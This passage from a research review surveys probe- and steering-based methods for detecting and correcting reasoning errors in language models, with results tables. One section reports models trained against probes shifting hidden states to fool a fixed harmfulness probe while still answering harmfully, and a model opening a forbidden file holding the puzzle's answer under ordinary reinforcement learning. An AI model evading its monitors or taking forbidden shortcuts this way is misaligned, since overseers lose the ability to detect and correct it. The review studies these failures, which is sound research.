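The rotation produced the right answer to 64% of the questions that Llama got wrong both with and without written reasoning, and to 70% of such questions for Qwen.

However, the researchers needed the right answer to build each direction. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", any state that pushes the model towards "yes" counts towards c⁺, whether or not it contains any reasoning. This could explain why the rotation raised Qwen's accuracy on Causal Judgement, a yes-or-no task, from 56% to 86%, even though the probe could hardly tell successful states from unsuccessful ones (AUROC 0.52). If successful states point to "yes" for some questions and "no" for others, one probe can't separate them from unsuccessful ones, but a direction built separately for each question will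 still give the right answer.

It is harder to push a model to a numerical answer this way, and the gains on numerical tasks are less consistent. Across the three numerical tasks, Llama averaged about 86% with the rotation and 77% with written reasoning, while Qwen averaged 81% with the rotation and 86% with written reasoning. Neither averaging the directions over a task nor training a model to predict the direction from the prompt improved on the answer-only prompt, so the method can't yet answer questions whose answers aren't already known.

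In both studies, the model continues from a prompt that doesn't contain its earlier mistake. Like rejecting 48 + 37 = 75 in a new conversation, this avoids consistency pressure instead of overcoming it. The experiments do show that hidden states from failed reasoning can redirect a model, contrary to a broad reading of Yuan and colleagues' claim. But these states transfer information about how to solve the problem, which is different from a signal that a step is wrong.

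Mehrafarin and Konstas also found that rotating the state fully towards c⁺ at every generated token, instead of once at the start, reduced accuracy to 6% in both models. An intervention with a useful direction can therefore fail because of its timing, which is another reason not to infer too much from Yuan and colleagues' failed blends.

### Going back when an alarm goes off

A system can also leave the hidden states alone until a monitor detects trouble, then delete some of the text and regenerate it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* points out that the right response depends on how the trace failed. Backtracking helps only if the system returns to a point before the step that caused the failure, and it doesn't help if the model couldn't solve the problem from the start.

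Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, built a system of this kind for Llama-3-8B. It doesn't use a trained probe. At each token t, it compares the direction of the hidden state at layer 16 with the direction one token earlier:

c(t) = h(t) · h(t − 1) / (‖h(t)‖ ‖h(t − 1)‖)

The system discards the latest token if c(t) falls below −0.6, meaning the state has nearly reversed direction, and the model is also very uncertain about the next token. It then adds a steering vector and generates that token again. The vectors come from earlier problems the model got wrong. Each is the difference between the model's hidden state in the wrong attempt and its hidden state when it reads the correct solution.

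| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 28.8% | 79.8% | 8.3% |
| Steering without the monitor | 29.0% | 80.5% | 1.7% |
| Asking the model to check each step | 19.8% | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| Majority vote among 16 attempts | 36.2% | 88.1% | 8.3% |
| Rollback with steering | 44.0% | 81.6% | 8.3% |

The gain was large on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It was small on the easier GSM8K problems and zero on 60 much harder problems from the AIME competition.

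The gain probably doesn't come from recognising errors. When the monitor raised an alarm, the model was on course for a wrong answer 78% of the time, but ordinary generation fails on 71% of these problems, so random alarms would have been right almost as often. The system also went back only 1.6 times per problem on average, replacing one token each time, yet it wrote about 750 tokens per problem, compared with about 250 per attempt in the majority vote. The longer reasoning may account for some of the improvement.

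Detecting failure and fixing it worked best at different layers. The monitor predicted wrong answers best at layer 14, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 at layer 16. But running the whole system at layer 14 gave an accuracy of only 29.2%. Gupta and Kumar suggest that layer 14 carries a better error signal but responds less well to steering. A simpler explanation is that they had calculated the steering vectors for layer 16.

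A monitor can also determine when to prompt a model to check its work. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) compares prompting in every case with prompting only when a predictor predicts failure, which happened in 12% of cases.

| Text added | Change in accuracy, always added | Change in accuracy, added when failure is expected |
|---|---|---|
| An extra step | −1.59 points | +0.91 points |
| A request to double-check | −11.70 points | +0.23 points |
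| "Wait, let me double check." | −30.50 points | −0.68 points |

Adding "Wait" removed most of the blind spot in Tsui's benchmark, where every problem contained an error. Here, where many of the answers were already right, adding it every time did a lot of harm. The predictor prevented nearly all of that harm but produced little improvement, partly because many of the errors it found were hard to fix. Adding a step corrected only 26 of the 90 wrong answers the predictor had flagged.

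*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for steering. Steering corrected some wrong answers but spoiled some right ones, so it was applied only when a predictor indicated that the model was likely to fail. The predictor forecasts failure from the hidden activity produced by the question alone, with an AUROC of 0.83 on AIME problems.

### Rewarding a model for what a probe reads

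Developers could instead use a probe's score as a reward during training, so that the model itself learns to act on the information. The best-developed example concerns factual claims, not reasoning steps. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to find claims in Gemma 3 12B's long answers that were probably false. The model then decided, in a separate context, whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the result, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for good retractions and corrections.

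The full system reduced false claims by 58%. The paper attributes 10 of those percentage points to the trained model making fewer false claims and 13 to its repair of claims that the probes flagged. The remaining 35 came from inserting the repairs into the answer before the model continued writing. This fits the experiments on snowballing and self-conditioning, because a corrected claim leaves less misinformation for later text to build on. But most of the benefit therefore depends on running probes alongside the model.

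Given 256 possible repairs of the same claim, the system's reward probes also chose successful ones nearly 15 percentage points more often than the model did when asked to grade the repairs itself. Yuan and colleagues' probe may have chosen poorly because it had learned to predict whether whole traces fail across different problems, whereas these probes had learned to judge repairs.

*Drop the Act* (2026) applies the idea to written reasoning, though not to its errors. It aims to reduce performative reasoning, in which a model goes on deliberating after it has settled on an answer. During training, each attempt receives

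reward = r if p < τ, and 0 otherwise

where r is the usual reward for a right answer, p is the probe's average score for performative reasoning, and τ is a threshold. A right answer with too much performative reasoning thus earns nothing. A similar rule could reward a model for correcting steps that a probe flags, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Whether a probe stays valid after training against it

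A model whose reward depends on a probe may learn to change the probe's reading without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) reports this in models trained to lower the score of a probe for harmful content. With a fixed probe, the models shifted their hidden states to the side of the probe's boundary classified as harmless, but their answers remained largely harmful. When the probe was updated throughout training, the answers became much less harmful, although the models rarely refused outright. For example, one model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

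In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show that it also matters how the score enters training. Let C be the penalty that the probe gives to a text, and p(text) the probability that the model writes it. Training changes the average penalty according to

∇E[C] = E[C · ∇ log p(text)] + E[∇C]

The log p term makes texts with high penalties less likely. The ∇C term changes the hidden states so that the same text gets a lower penalty. Researchers can drop the ∇C term by treating the score as a fixed number, which removes the most direct way to fool the probe.

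Fel and colleagues tested both versions on Qwen3.5-9B with a number puzzle. The puzzle came with a file that contained the target number, and the model had been told not to open it. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this behaviour in both versions, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

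| Probe's accuracy at detecting forbidden file access | Original probe | New probe trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | – |
| After training with the ∇C part | 57% | 97–98% |
| After training without it | 87–90% | 97–98% |

Guessing would give 50%. The hidden states still contained the information in both cases, but the original probe could no longer read it reliably after training that included the ∇C part. In a similar experiment on harmful answers, newly trained probes still worked after long training of this kind, but an original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

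Leaving out the ∇C part doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. After long enough training, a model rewarded for low harmfulness scores began writing long moralising passages or repeated refusals, even though the probe's scores came from a frozen copy of the original model. An error probe could have the same problem. Kirin's probe mainly detected answers that concluded too soon, so a model could lower its error score just by delaying the conclusion.

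Prasad and colleagues also ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. After 360 training steps, the probes chose repairs as well from the trained model's hidden states as from the frozen copy's, so training had not made them unreliable. The researchers acknowledge that longer training could change this result.

A probe can also remain accurate even if the model doesn't learn to use the information the probe detects. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes models that gave the same verdict in every case after reinforcement learning, although a probe fitted before training could still detect information in their hidden states that was no longer reflected in the verdict. Besides showing that the probe still works, researchers would therefore have to show that the model corrects more of its natural errors without changing more right answers to wrong ones.

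### The interventions compared

The table below groups the interventions by where they act. Their results use different measures, so a method with a larger number isn't necessarily more useful. Some also depend on help that isn't available in ordinary use, such as the right answer. Steering along a probe's error direction had little effect, but giving the model the correct number or changing who appeared to have made the error had much larger effects.

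| Acts on | Intervention | Model and task | Result | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Asking again about flagged steps (Sun and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B, addition in word problems | 11.8% of flagged errors fixed | None |
| Context | Adding "Wait" (Tsui) | 14 open models, injected errors | Blind spot 89.3% smaller | None, but every problem contained an error |
| Context | Revising only wrong answers (Yuan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, competition maths | +1 point | Knowing which answers are wrong |
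| Context | Inserting repairs of flagged claims (Prasad and colleagues) | Gemma 3 12B, long factual answers | 35 points of a 58% cut in false claims | None |
| Role | Steering towards the user's turn (Tsui) | Llama-3.1-8B, word problems | Recovery from 1.9% to 25.8% | None |
| Layer | Adding the layer-22 state to layer 1 (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, repeated addition errors | Detection up by about 81 points | None |
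| Layer | Subtracting the error direction (Yuan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, competition maths | −6 to +4 points | None |
| Layer | Equal blend with states from a correct trace (Yuan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B, competition maths | 65% to 0% | A correct trace |
| Layer | Best single patch from written reasoning (Mehrafarin and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Answer-only accuracy from 8.7% to 99.5% | The right answer |
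| Layer | Rotation towards the question's own direction (Mehrafarin and Konstas) | Llama 3.1 8B, 25 tasks | Answer-only accuracy from 46% to 85% | The right answer |
| Decoding | Choosing among 12 attempts by probe (Yuan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B, competition maths | 62%, against 75% for majority vote | None |
| Decoding | Rollback with steering (Gupta and Kumar) | Llama-3-8B, MATH-500 | 28.8% to 44.0% | None |
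| Decoding | Risk contraction (Chakrabarti) | Qwen3-14B, long factual answers | Unsupported claims from 22% to 9% | A stronger model |
| Training | Corrected errors in pretraining text (Ye and colleagues) | Small model, synthetic word problems | 78% to 94% | None |
| Training | Rewards from probes (Prasad and colleagues) | Gemma 3 12B, long factual answers | 10% fewer false claims without probes running | None |
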